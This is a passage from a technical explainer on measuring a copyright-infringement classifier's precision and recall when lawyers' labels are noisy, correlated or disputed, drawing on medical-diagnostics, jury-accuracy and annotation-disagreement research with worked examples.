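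*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that the classifier that performs best on wrongly labeled data is generally not the one that performs best on correctly labeled data. The exception is when classifiers are compared by balanced error, the average of the share of positives missed and the share of negatives wrongly flagged. Independent label errors shrink the differences in balanced error between classifiers but don't change their ranking. However, balanced error weights both rates equally, which may not suit a company that cares mainly about precision.

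A developer who knows how often the labelers wrongly mark lawful outputs can work backwards to the true recall:

true recall = (flagged and labeled positive − b × flagged) / (labeled positive − b × all outputs)

With b = 5%, the formula gives the correct value, 33.75/37.5 = 90%. If the developer believed b was 4%, the formula would give 73%, and at 6% it would give an impossible 119%.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested an equivalent correction in simulations. The correction worked well when the errors were independent and the researchers knew the error rates, but it could give impossible results when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. It also failed when the test and the reference standard tended to make the same mistakes. Methods exist for estimating label error, but when violations are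 rare, even a small mistake in the estimate can matter a lot.

### When labelers and classifier make the same mistakes

The labeler's errors and the classifier's errors are often not independent. Both may mistake a long but lawful quotation in a book review for infringement, or miss a story that copies a novel's plot but not its wording. A classifier trained on labels from the same team may have learned the team's mistakes.

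When the classifier and the labelers make the same mistake, it counts as a correct answer and raises the measured scores. In the next table, each makes as many mistakes as before, and only the number of shared mistakes changes.

| Overlap | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 41.5% | 43.9% |
| Labelers share half of the classifier's mistakes | 66.2% | 70.0% |
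| Labelers share all of the classifier's mistakes | 94.6% | 100% |

In the last row, the classifier looks nearly perfect although more than half of the outputs it flags are lawful.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a similar example. A new typhoid test catches 80% of cases, and the reference test catches half of them and never gives a false positive. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured recall is 80%, which is correct. If their results for typhoid patients have a correlation of 0.4, its measured recall is 96%.

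Foody simulated an even more extreme case, in which a classifier did no better than chance, getting half of the positives and half of the negatives right. The labels were wrong on 30% of items, all of which the classifier also got wrong. The classifier would therefore match the labels on 80% of items.

Agreement among labelers does not rule out this problem. McHugh and colleagues point out that doctors who share a bias will agree and may all be wrong.

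Mistakes that a classifier shares with the reference labels are particularly misleading in comparisons. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that an imperfect reference standard often had little effect on the estimated difference in recall or specificity between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors closely matched the reference's and the other's did not. A company risks this bias when it compares its own classifier with a competitor's using labels from the team that trained its own.

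### Errors near the legal line

The classifier and the labelers can make mistakes on the same outputs even if the classifier has learned nothing from the labelers, because some outputs are hard for both. Lawyers will rarely mark a pancake recipe as infringing, but they may well mislabel the mapmaker story.

Suppose 115 of the 1,000 outputs are borderline, of which 20 infringe and 95 do not. All of the classifier's mistakes are on these outputs, and the labelers in effect toss a coin for each one. On average, the labelers make the same number of mistakes as before, missing 10 infringing outputs and wrongly marking 47.5 lawful ones. But their labels now match half of the classifier's mistakes, so measured precision is 66.2% and measured recall is 70.0%, as in the middle row of the table above.

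Random errors on all outputs made precision look too low in this example, while errors near the line make it look too high. Recall looks too low either way. A developer who knew only that the labelers had made 57.5 mistakes could not tell whether the reported precision was too high or too low.

### Majority votes and discarded items

When labelers disagree, developers usually take a majority vote or discard the disputed items. The results depend on where the mistakes come from. In the next table, three labelers judge every output, each with the error rates from the original example. In one case, they make mistakes at random across all outputs. In the other, they choose labels at random, with equal odds, for the 115 borderline outputs and make no mistakes elsewhere.

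| Labels used | Random slips: precision | Random slips: recall | Borderline coin tosses: precision | Borderline coin tosses: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 41.5% | 43.9% | 66.2% | 70.0% |
| Majority of three | 44.0% | 78.7% | 66.2% | 70.0% |
| Only unanimous items | 35.9% | 89.6% | 82.9% | 85.2% |

True precision and recall on all 1,000 outputs are still 48.6% and 90%. A majority vote removes many random slips, which brings measured recall much closer to its true value. It doesn't make the coin tosses more accurate, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as one. Voting makes errors more likely when most lawyers misjudge an output. If 60% do, a majority of three will be wrong about 65% of the time, and larger panels will be wrong more often.

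Discarding disputed items changes which outputs the score describes. If the labelers decide borderline outputs by coin toss, they will disagree on about 86 of the 1,000 outputs. Discarding those raises measured precision by almost 17 percentage points, although the classifier is no better. If the labelers instead make random slips, discarding disputed outputs lowers measured precision, because they disagree more often about infringing outputs and removing these makes infringement rarer in the test set.

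The same choice arises in trials of medical tests. McHugh and colleagues analyzed a test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using diagnoses from three outside experts and the doctors at each hospital. They reported ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Patients included | Number | ROC AUC | Recall | Precision |
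|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts and hospital doctors all agreed | 290 | 0.887 | 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Most outside experts agreed | 410 | 0.852 | 94.4% | 53.3% |
| All patients, with a diagnosis forced if necessary | 447 | 0.818 | 92.1% | 53.8% |

McHugh and colleagues added random errors to the diagnoses of the 290 undisputed patients to see whether wrong diagnoses could explain the fall in AUC. With 7.5% of diagnoses wrong, AUC fell to 0.815, almost the same as for all 447 patients. But precision fell to 46.5% in the simulation and rose in the real data, so random errors are not the whole explanation. The disputed patients may also have been harder for the test to classify, in which case its results on the undisputed patients overstated its accuracy.

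The same ambiguity affects the higher precision that von Cossel reported on lay labels after removing disputed posts. Discarding disputed items can also leave very little data. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), six people rated how well 400 descriptions of software changes captured the changes, and they were unanimous on only 34.

### Scoring against each annotator

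Another approach keeps every annotator's answer and measures how many people would agree with the classifier, so it no longer assumes that there is one correct answer. An annotator who disagrees with the majority may have a different opinion or may have made a mistake. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to separate the two by estimating each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times.

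The method uses cases in which an annotator labeled the same item twice. If people depart from their primary label with probability q, they will contradict themselves with probability 2q(1 − q). For one group of disputed comments, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a q of 17.6%. For a yes-or-no question, the estimated share of people whose primary label is "yes" is then

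(observed share − q) / (1 − 2q)

with negative results set to zero. If six out of ten annotators called one of these comments toxic, this gives about 65%. Removing the slips makes the majority larger but does not remove the minority. The method then draws at least ten primary labels for each item in these proportions and scores the classifier's single decision against each of them.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity. They scored a typical classifier and an "oracle" that always outputs the annotators' majority label and so gets a perfect score on ordinary gold labels.

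| | Classifier, majority labels | Classifier, primary labels | Oracle, primary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 52.7% | 51.4% | 77.4% |
| Recall | 82.7% | 49.9% | 49.4% |

The classifier's recall fell sharply, while its precision hardly changed. Many comments probably had a minority who considered them toxic, and each of those opinions counts as a missed positive. But the classifier gets partial credit when it flags a comment that only a minority considered toxic.

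Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of recall, since a classifier that flagged everything would have 100% recall. The ordinary classifier in the table also has slightly higher recall than the oracle.

The adjusted scores are rough estimates. When the researchers estimated q from patterns across annotators rather than from repeated answers, the oracle's recall was 62.3% instead of 49.4%. They also tested the method on 577 comments that some annotators had labeled at least three times, which gave a better estimate of those annotators' primary labels. The adjustment brought the oracle's accuracy only 27% closer to the figure based on these labels, so much of the effect of slips remained.

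The method also cannot show whether an annotator is right. If the mapmaker story infringes but 30% of lawyers believe it does not, a classifier that correctly flags it will lose credit because those lawyers disagree. The score is best read as the share of people who would accept the classifier's decisions.

Researchers have since developed many ways to keep each annotator's answers. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, a paper from the same year, calls attempts to fix datasets by minimizing disagreement "a gross oversimplification". *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, describes measures that score predictions for each annotator separately, and others that check whether a model reproduces which annotators tend to agree with each other.

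*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such models made larger errors when predicting people who often disagreed with everyone else. It found no significant effect from having little data about a particular annotator, which the researchers had expected to be the problem. An average score across lawyers could therefore hide poor predictions for those with unusual views.

### Whether human agreement sets a ceiling

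Researchers often say that a classifier cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. For example, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) proposed in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance. If this were true, a developer could stop trying to improve a classifier once it agreed with lawyers as well as they agreed with each other.

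The original example shows why the claim is wrong. Suppose a second labeler has the same error rates as the first, and their mistakes are independent. Measured against the first labeler's answers, the second labeler's precision, recall and F1 are all 39.3%, the classifier's F1 is 42.6%, and a perfect classifier's F1 would be 58.2%. The perfect classifier scores higher than the second labeler because it disagrees with the first labeler only when the first is wrong, while the second labeler's own mistakes also cause disagreements.

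Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether agreement between annotators limits a model's measured performance. Two artificial annotators labeled separate halves of the training data, and both labeled the same 100 test items. A simple model trained on their answers had an average F1 of 0.67 against each annotator, compared with 0.58 between the annotators, because it had learned the pattern behind their answers without their random errors.

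The model's advantage grew when one annotator was systematically stricter than the other, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that scored better than human agreement.

Human agreement can still exceed a model's score when people have information that the model lacks. In the simulations, the annotators sometimes used a second piece of information that the researchers had withheld from the model. If this information mattered enough and the annotators were consistent, they agreed with each other more than the model agreed with them. This could easily happen with copyright if lawyers have the novel and the license records but the classifier has only the conversation. The classifier is then limited by what it can read, so giving it the same documents might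 raise its score.

A classifier can also exceed human agreement by imitating one group of labelers. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that models for detecting abnormal brain recordings scored higher on one dataset than the usual agreement between experts would suggest they could. A single team had labeled that dataset, so the models may have learned that team's judgment, and their high scores do not show that other experts would agree with them.

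Comparisons with human agreement can also be unfair to people. Researchers often score a model against the combined answer of several raters, which is less noisy than any one person's answer, and then compare this with how well individual raters match each other. He and colleagues scored people in the same way as the model, by comparing each rater with the combined answer of the others. They tested GPT-4 on how well the 400 descriptions explained the reasons for software changes, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

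| | GPT-4 with combined answer | Raters with each other | One rater with the others' combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 descriptions | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The 200 most disputed | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

GPT-4 seemed to beat the raters on all the descriptions, but a single rater did slightly better than GPT-4 when scored the same way. On the disputed descriptions, most of GPT-4's lead disappeared, and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

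Selecting disputed items creates a further bias. The raters are certain to agree poorly on items chosen because they disagreed, while a model that played no part in the selection does not have this disadvantage. GPT-4 Turbo appeared to do much better than people on the most disputed summaries of computer code. But when He and colleagues replaced the model with a human rater and used only the other raters to select the summaries, that person appeared to have a similar lead.

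A developer could make the same comparison with copyright lawyers by leaving out one lawyer at a time and scoring both that lawyer and the classifier against the combined answer of the others. He and colleagues recommend at least four raters, because with three, the combined answer comes from only two people and is hardly less noisy than a single opinion.

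## Estimating accuracy without a trusted label

To correct a classifier's score for label errors, a developer has to know how often the labelers were wrong. Statisticians have developed methods, mostly for medical tests, that estimate this without the correct labels by using how often raters agree with each other. These methods still assume that every item has a right answer, even though nobody knows it.

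### What agreement alone can show

Suppose two lawyers label the same outputs as infringing or lawful and agree on a share *a* of them. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Whenever they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between

(1 − a)/2 and (1 + a)/2

If two raters agree 78% of the time, as Kalven and Zeisel found judges and juries did, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 11% to 89%. The lower figure applies if they are wrong whenever they agree, and the upper figure if they are right whenever they agree. One rater could also be right every time and the other only 78% of the time. Two lawyers who agree about everything could both be right about every output or both be wrong about every output. A developer has to make further assumptions to narrow the range.

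### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

A developer who knew the correct labels could easily see which lawyers were accurate, and knowing which lawyers were accurate would make the correct labels easier to work out. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, start with a guess, then alternate between estimating the correct labels and estimating each observer's accuracy, using each estimate to update the other. They designed the method for patient records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable.

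Suppose three lawyers, A, B and C, each say whether 1,000 outputs infringe copyright. The last column shows what the algorithm eventually concludes.

| A | B | C | Outputs | Majority vote | Estimated chance of infringement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 147 | Infringing | 98% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 48 | Infringing | 75% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 48 | Infringing | 75% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 43 | Infringing | 37% |
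| Yes | No | No | 57 | Lawful | 16% |
| No | Yes | No | 112 | Lawful | 4% |
| No | No | Yes | 112 | Lawful | 4% |
| No | No | No | 433 | Lawful | 0.2% |

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the majority vote, which labels 286 outputs infringing and 714 lawful.
2. Treat these labels as correct and calculate each lawyer's error rates. A marked 85% of the infringing outputs and 8% of the lawful ones. B and C each marked 83.2% and 15.7%.
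3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each output infringes. For the 43 outputs that only A considered lawful, multiply the prevalence by the probability of each vote. This gives 0.286 × 0.15 × 0.832 × 0.832 = 0.030 if they infringe and 0.714 × 0.92 × 0.157 × 0.157 = 0.016 if they do not. The chance of infringement is 0.030/(0.030 + 0.016), or about 65%.
4. Go back to step 2, now counting each of those outputs as 65% infringing and 35% lawful. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

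The 65% falls to 57% in the next round, then to 53%, and finally settles at 37%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It estimates that a quarter of the outputs infringe, that A catches 90% of these and wrongly marks 10% of lawful outputs as infringing, and that B and C each catch 80% and wrongly mark 20%.

The algorithm assigns A's label to the 43 outputs instead of the majority's because it estimates that A is more accurate than B or C. The evidence is that A agrees with each colleague on 74% of the outputs, while B and C agree with each other on only 68%. A developer could add the classifier as a fourth rater and estimate its recall and precision in the same way.

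In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) used the method to label word meanings in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. It gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had low agreement, and cost less than half as much as the usual approach.

The estimates would fit the votes equally well if they were all reversed, so that three-quarters of the outputs infringed and A caught only 10% of them. A developer therefore has to assume that the lawyers do better than chance. Starting from the majority vote usually builds in this assumption, and *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide to the statistical software Stan, includes it in the model's starting probabilities.

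### Two raters and two groups

Hiring three lawyers for every output is expensive. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two raters can be enough if they judge two groups of items with different prevalence.

Two tests can give a patient four combinations of results. The shares of patients with each combination add up to 100%, so one group of patients provides only three independent numbers. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each test's false positive and false negative rates. If the tests have the same error rates in a second group, that group provides three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are enough numbers to estimate all six unknowns.

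Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

They estimated that 2.7% of the people tested in the school district had tuberculosis, compared with 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These miss rates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that other researchers found in 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture.

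A developer could try this with one lawyer and one classifier, using responses to requests for song lyrics as one group and ordinary conversations as the other. Infringement would be much more common among the lyrics. However, copied lyrics are easier to recognize than a copied plot, so the lawyer and the classifier would probably each have different error rates in the two groups, which the method does not allow.

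### When raters share mistakes

Both methods also assume that raters make mistakes independently, given the correct answer. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, although their own example used two skin tests.

Lawyers have much more in common. They study the same leading cases, often from the same textbooks, and may rely on the same mistaken summary of a recent ruling. Some outputs are also hard for everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of annotators who looked for names in a text and tended to miss the same ones.

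Suppose B and C trained together and now give identical labels, which are right 80% of the time. A is still right 90% of the time, and A's mistakes are independent of theirs. The algorithm would estimate that B and C are 100% accurate, because it assumes that mistakes are independent, and two people who made independent mistakes would sometimes disagree. It would estimate A's accuracy at 74%, which is how often A agrees with them, and so rank the most accurate lawyer last.

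When raters share mistakes, accuracy usually looks too high, at least for those raters. Treating the most senior lawyer's labels as correct doesn't solve this problem. Walter and Irwig point out that treating a senior clinician as infallible biases everyone else's estimated error rates.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that AI classifiers consistently got wrong and found that dermatologists struggled with them too. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference label (kappa) was 0.61 on a control set and 0.08 on these images.

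### Panels of language models

Many developers now use several language models as judges instead of human raters. Recent studies find that these models' mistakes are not independent, even when the models come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item.

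*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger panel. All 32 models disagreed with the human gold label on 50 items across three datasets, and the panel's majority vote beat the best single model on only one of the three. The paper notes that difficult items alone could cause these shared disagreements. Some of the gold labels may also be wrong, because both studies used tasks like the one on which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found lasting disagreement among people.

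*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On these questions, one model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

Choosing models from different families may help only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share also depends on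 each model's own error rate, and a model whose errors are more independent can be less accurate.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They present each claim along with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For copyright, a developer could ask two models whether a story infringes and, separately, whether it is lawful. If both models say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake about the same story. Counting such cases gives a minimum rate of shared error without assuming that the models' errors are independent.

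In their tests of the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, and the check could prove that at least 11% were. It cannot detect the rest, because two models are consistent if they both call an infringing story lawful and deny that it infringes. The check therefore finds the fewest errors when the models rarely contradict themselves, however often they are wrong.

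### How accurate are juries?

In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2007) applied this kind of reasoning to criminal trials. He used Kalven and Zeisel's data and, from the later study by Eisenberg and colleagues, 290 trials held in 2000 and 2001 in four US cities and counties. Not counting hung juries, the judge and jury agreed in 79.8% of the older trials and 76.9% of the newer ones.

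If judge and jury are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives

p = ½ (1 ± √(2a − 1))

For the newer trials, p is either 87% or 13%. The rate of agreement fits both values, so Spencer chose the higher one. The same formula gives 89% for the older trials.

Spencer considers these figures optimistic because judge and jury hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may fool both. He also thinks judges are probably more accurate than juries on average. If judges were 10 percentage points more accurate, the estimate for juries in the newer trials would fall from 87% to 82%. The formula could also underestimate accuracy, for example if jurors noticed which verdict the judge favored and reacted against it.

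He then fitted a more detailed model to 271 of the newer trials, using judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence. With a conviction as the positive label, the estimates were:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 83% | 90% | 86% | 75% |
| Judge | 88% | 87% | 98% | 63% |

This implies that juries convicted a quarter of the defendants who were not guilty, and that one in ten convictions was wrong. But the results depended heavily on the model. A version with no direct link between guilt and the strength of the evidence implied that juries convicted only 6% of defendants who were not guilty, and another implied that 94% of all defendants were not guilty. Spencer rejected both because they fit the data worse, and described his estimates as "no basis for action other than future studies".

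The law firm Bennett & Bennett (2007) objected to people who used the 87% figure to argue for abolishing juries. Spencer had assumed that judges were as accurate as juries, so his result could not show that judges would do better. The objection has force, because judges and juries would also agree in 76.9% of trials if juries were always right and judges were wrong in the other 23.1%. Spencer's 87% is also only slightly below 88%, the highest average accuracy of judge and jury that the agreement rate allows, so most of its apparent precision comes from choosing the optimistic solution. The firm defended Spencer against the charge that he had decided which juries were wrong, since his method estimates an overall rate without judging any particular verdict.

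It is also unclear what counts as a correct verdict in these estimates. If a guilty defendant goes free because the evidence is weak, the verdict is wrong about the facts but right under the law. Spencer wanted his detailed model to measure factual guilt, but it used only verdicts and ratings of evidence. When judge and jury both acquit because the case is weak, the model may count the defendant as not guilty even if he committed the crime. A developer who applied such a model to lawyers' labels would have a similar problem, because the "right answer" it inferred might reflect the law, a likely verdict, or a habit the lawyers share.

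### Uncertain diagnoses in dermatology

Dawid and Skene's method gives a probability for each possible label, but developers often reduce these probabilities to a single label before scoring a classifier. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) keeps the uncertainty in the score instead.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that two of three lawyers say the mapmaker story infringes. If the three are a random sample of the profession, and every split of opinion in the profession was equally likely beforehand, the chance that most lawyers would call it infringing is 69%. A classifier that flags the story then scores 0.69 instead of 1. If all three had said it infringes, the chance would be 94%.

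A reliability setting controls how much to trust each vote. If each lawyer's vote counted as ten, the 69% would become 96%. Stutz and colleagues did not know the right value for this setting, so they reported results for a range of values.

Stutz and colleagues tested the approach on skin images from a dataset with 419 possible conditions. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) gives the number of test cases as 1,949. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses for each case. Earlier work had combined these rankings into a single top diagnosis and counted a classifier as correct if that diagnosis was among its three best guesses. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate 1,000 plausible versions of the combined ranking and scored four classifiers against each version.

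In one case, the top diagnosis could have been either a hemangioma, which is usually harmless, or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier included the hemangioma but not the melanoma in its three guesses, and it was correct in 70% of the versions. That figure fell to 52% with a different statistical model for combining the rankings.

The top diagnosis was in substantial doubt in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's overall accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favorable versions of the labels, and the usual single labels typically made accuracy look too high. When the researchers required classifiers to match the top two or three diagnoses, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the classifiers changed. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns of a related bias, in which single labels favor models that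 match them over models that predict realistic uncertainty.

Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most doubtful cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and found few clear mistakes. A biopsy could in principle settle many of these cases, but there may be no equivalent test for the mapmaker story.

### When an output has no right answer

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each output either infringes or does not, so it assigns every output a probability of infringing. If Hart was right that some legal questions have no answer until a court decides them, the method will still assign a probability to outputs that raise those questions, and it may be close to 100%.

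Suppose lawyers are divided into two schools of thought about copied plots, and the law does not settle which is correct. The strict school considers 100 plot-copying stories infringing, and the lenient school considers them lawful. Both schools agree that another 200 outputs infringe and that 700 do not.

If a developer hires two strict lawyers and one lenient one, the algorithm labels all 100 disputed stories as infringing and estimates that the lenient lawyer misses a third of infringements. With two lenient lawyers and one strict one, it labels the same stories lawful and counts the strict lawyer's objections as false alarms. It assigns these labels with complete certainty both times, because the two lawyers from the same school never disagree. A classifier that flags only the 200 undisputed infringements has a recall of 67% with the strict panel and 100% with the lenient one.

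Majority labels can also make expertise look worthless. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the right answer is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If the profession is evenly split on the 100 stories, a careful lawyer and a coin toss will each match another lawyer's labels only half the time on average.

A developer can't use any of these methods to determine whether the two schools disagree about a hidden fact or about a question that the law leaves open. The developer might find out by asking each of the lawyers for a response set, meaning every label they would accept as reasonable.

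## Scoring a classifier against the spread of expert opinion

If three of five lawyers call the mapmaker story infringing, a majority vote gives it the same gold label as a story that all five call infringing. A soft label keeps the difference by recording the share of raters who chose each answer, so the mapmaker story gets 0.6 for infringing.

### Expected precision and recall

Suppose five copyright lawyers label ten chatbot outputs. The vote share is the proportion who call an output infringing:

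| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer can use these shares in place of yes-or-no labels:

expected precision = sum of vote shares over flagged outputs / number of flagged outputs

expected recall = sum of vote shares over flagged outputs / sum of vote shares over all outputs

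If the lawyers were unanimous about everything, these would be ordinary precision and recall.

Classifier A flags outputs 1 to 5. A majority of the lawyers considers exactly those five infringing, so A scores 100% on both precision and recall against majority labels. The lawyers cast 25 votes on the flagged outputs, 19 of them for infringement, so the vote shares of those outputs add up to 3.8 and expected precision is 3.8/5 = 76%. Across all ten outputs they cast 23 votes for infringement, so the vote shares add up to 4.6 and expected recall is 3.8/4.6 = 83%.

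Classifier A could not have done better with five flags. Its expected precision is 24 percentage points short of 100% only because the lawyers disagree. If it flagged only outputs 1 and 2, its expected precision would rise to 100%, but its expected recall would fall to 43%. A developer who reports expected precision should therefore also report the highest value any classifier could reach with the same number of flags.

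Vote shares can also change which classifier looks better:

| Classifier | Outputs flagged | Precision and recall, majority labels | Expected precision | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100% | 76% | 83% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| C | 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 80% | 56% | 61% |

B makes four mistakes when scored against the majority labels, and C makes two. But all of B's mistakes are on outputs the lawyers disagree about. C misses an output that all five lawyers consider infringing and flags one that all five consider lawful.

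### Scoring probabilities

Many classifiers return a probability, which a developer can compare with the vote share before choosing a flagging threshold. A common measure is cross-entropy. If q is the vote share and p is the classifier's probability of infringement, then

cross-entropy = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower is better. For an output with a vote share of 0.6, the results are:

| Classifier's probability | Cross-entropy, majority label | Cross-entropy, vote share |
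|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.23 |

When experts split 60–40 on an output, scoring against the majority label rewards a classifier for being nearly certain. If the classifier is scored against the vote share instead, the best answer is 60%. That answer still has a cross-entropy of 0.67, whereas a perfect answer on a unanimous output scores zero, so cross-entropy is hard to compare between test sets with different amounts of disagreement.

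*Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of calibration. A classifier has good confidence calibration if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A classifier has good human calibration if its probabilities match the share of people who chose each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the error is the distance between p and q.

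Expected calibration error and human calibration can conflict. A classifier that returned exactly the vote shares in the example would be 60% confident in the majority's answer on the five disputed outputs, and would match that answer every time. Its expected calibration error would be 40 percentage points on those outputs and 20 on all ten, which looks like serious underconfidence, even though its human calibration would be perfect.

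### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

When several judges vote on a case, their votes form a soft label. Xu and colleagues extracted the votes from about 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Applicants often allege that a country violated several articles of the European Convention, and the judges vote on each one, so the judgments yielded 17,604 case-article pairs. The judges split on only about 7% of these pairs. In roughly 60% of the split votes by seven-judge Chambers, a single judge dissented.

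The researchers trained a language model to predict from the facts of a case which of the alleged violations the Court would find. They then tried two adjustments. One was to train the model on vote shares instead of outcomes. The other was temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by a constant. With the constant they describe, 5.5, a probability of 99% becomes 70%. The test covered 1,463 unanimous pairs and 112 split ones:

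| Model | Votes | F1 | Expected calibration error | Distance from vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unanimous | 69.3 | 23.3 | 25.1 |
| Original | Split | 53.7 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Trained on vote shares | Unanimous | 67.3 | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| Trained on vote shares | Split | 46.2 | 28.5 | 40.7 |
| Temperature scaling | Unanimous | 69.3 | 3.0 | 37.2 |
| Temperature scaling | Split | 53.7 | 8.0 | 28.3 |

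The original model did much worse on cases where the judges disagreed. But among those cases, its difficulty with a case had almost no correlation with how evenly the judges split (r = −0.07).

Training on vote shares barely improved human calibration, probably because 93% of the votes were unanimous and so gave the model the same labels as before. Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the expected calibration error but raised the average distance between the model and the judges from 26.2 to 36.6 points. Scaling brought the model closer to the split votes, but Xu and colleagues do not count this as a success because it had pushed most probabilities towards the middle, while a typical split vote is six to one.

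A low probability can therefore mean that judges would disagree, or that the model is bad at predicting cases on which they would all agree. A company that sends every output with a score near 50% to a lawyer would get both kinds of case, but it would learn about the law only from those on which judges would disagree.

Xu and colleagues also looked for what divides the judges. Votes were slightly more divided when the defending country ranked high on a democracy index. They were also more divided when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group, although the published test statistic for this (t = −1.89) implies a p-value of at least 0.05, not the reported 0.006. Votes were slightly less divided in cases that the Court designates as "key". Experts suggested that the Court prefers to give this status to cases on which its judges agreed, so a test set of key cases may understate disagreement.

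The judges also vote after discussing the case with each other. Lawyers who label chatbot outputs alone would probably split more often.

### Asking for every reasonable answer

A vote share of 0.6 might mean that the five lawyers are firmly divided, or that all five think the question could go either way and picked an answer because the form required one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this ambiguity affects tests of LLM judges, language models that rate the outputs of other AI systems. They compared response sets, in which raters select every reasonable answer, with forced choices, in which raters must pick one.

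Suppose 100 lawyers read the mapmaker story, and those who would accept either label lean towards "lawful" when they have to choose:

| Labels the lawyer would accept | Lawyers | Choose "infringing" | Choose "lawful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "infringing" | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Only "lawful" | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Either | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

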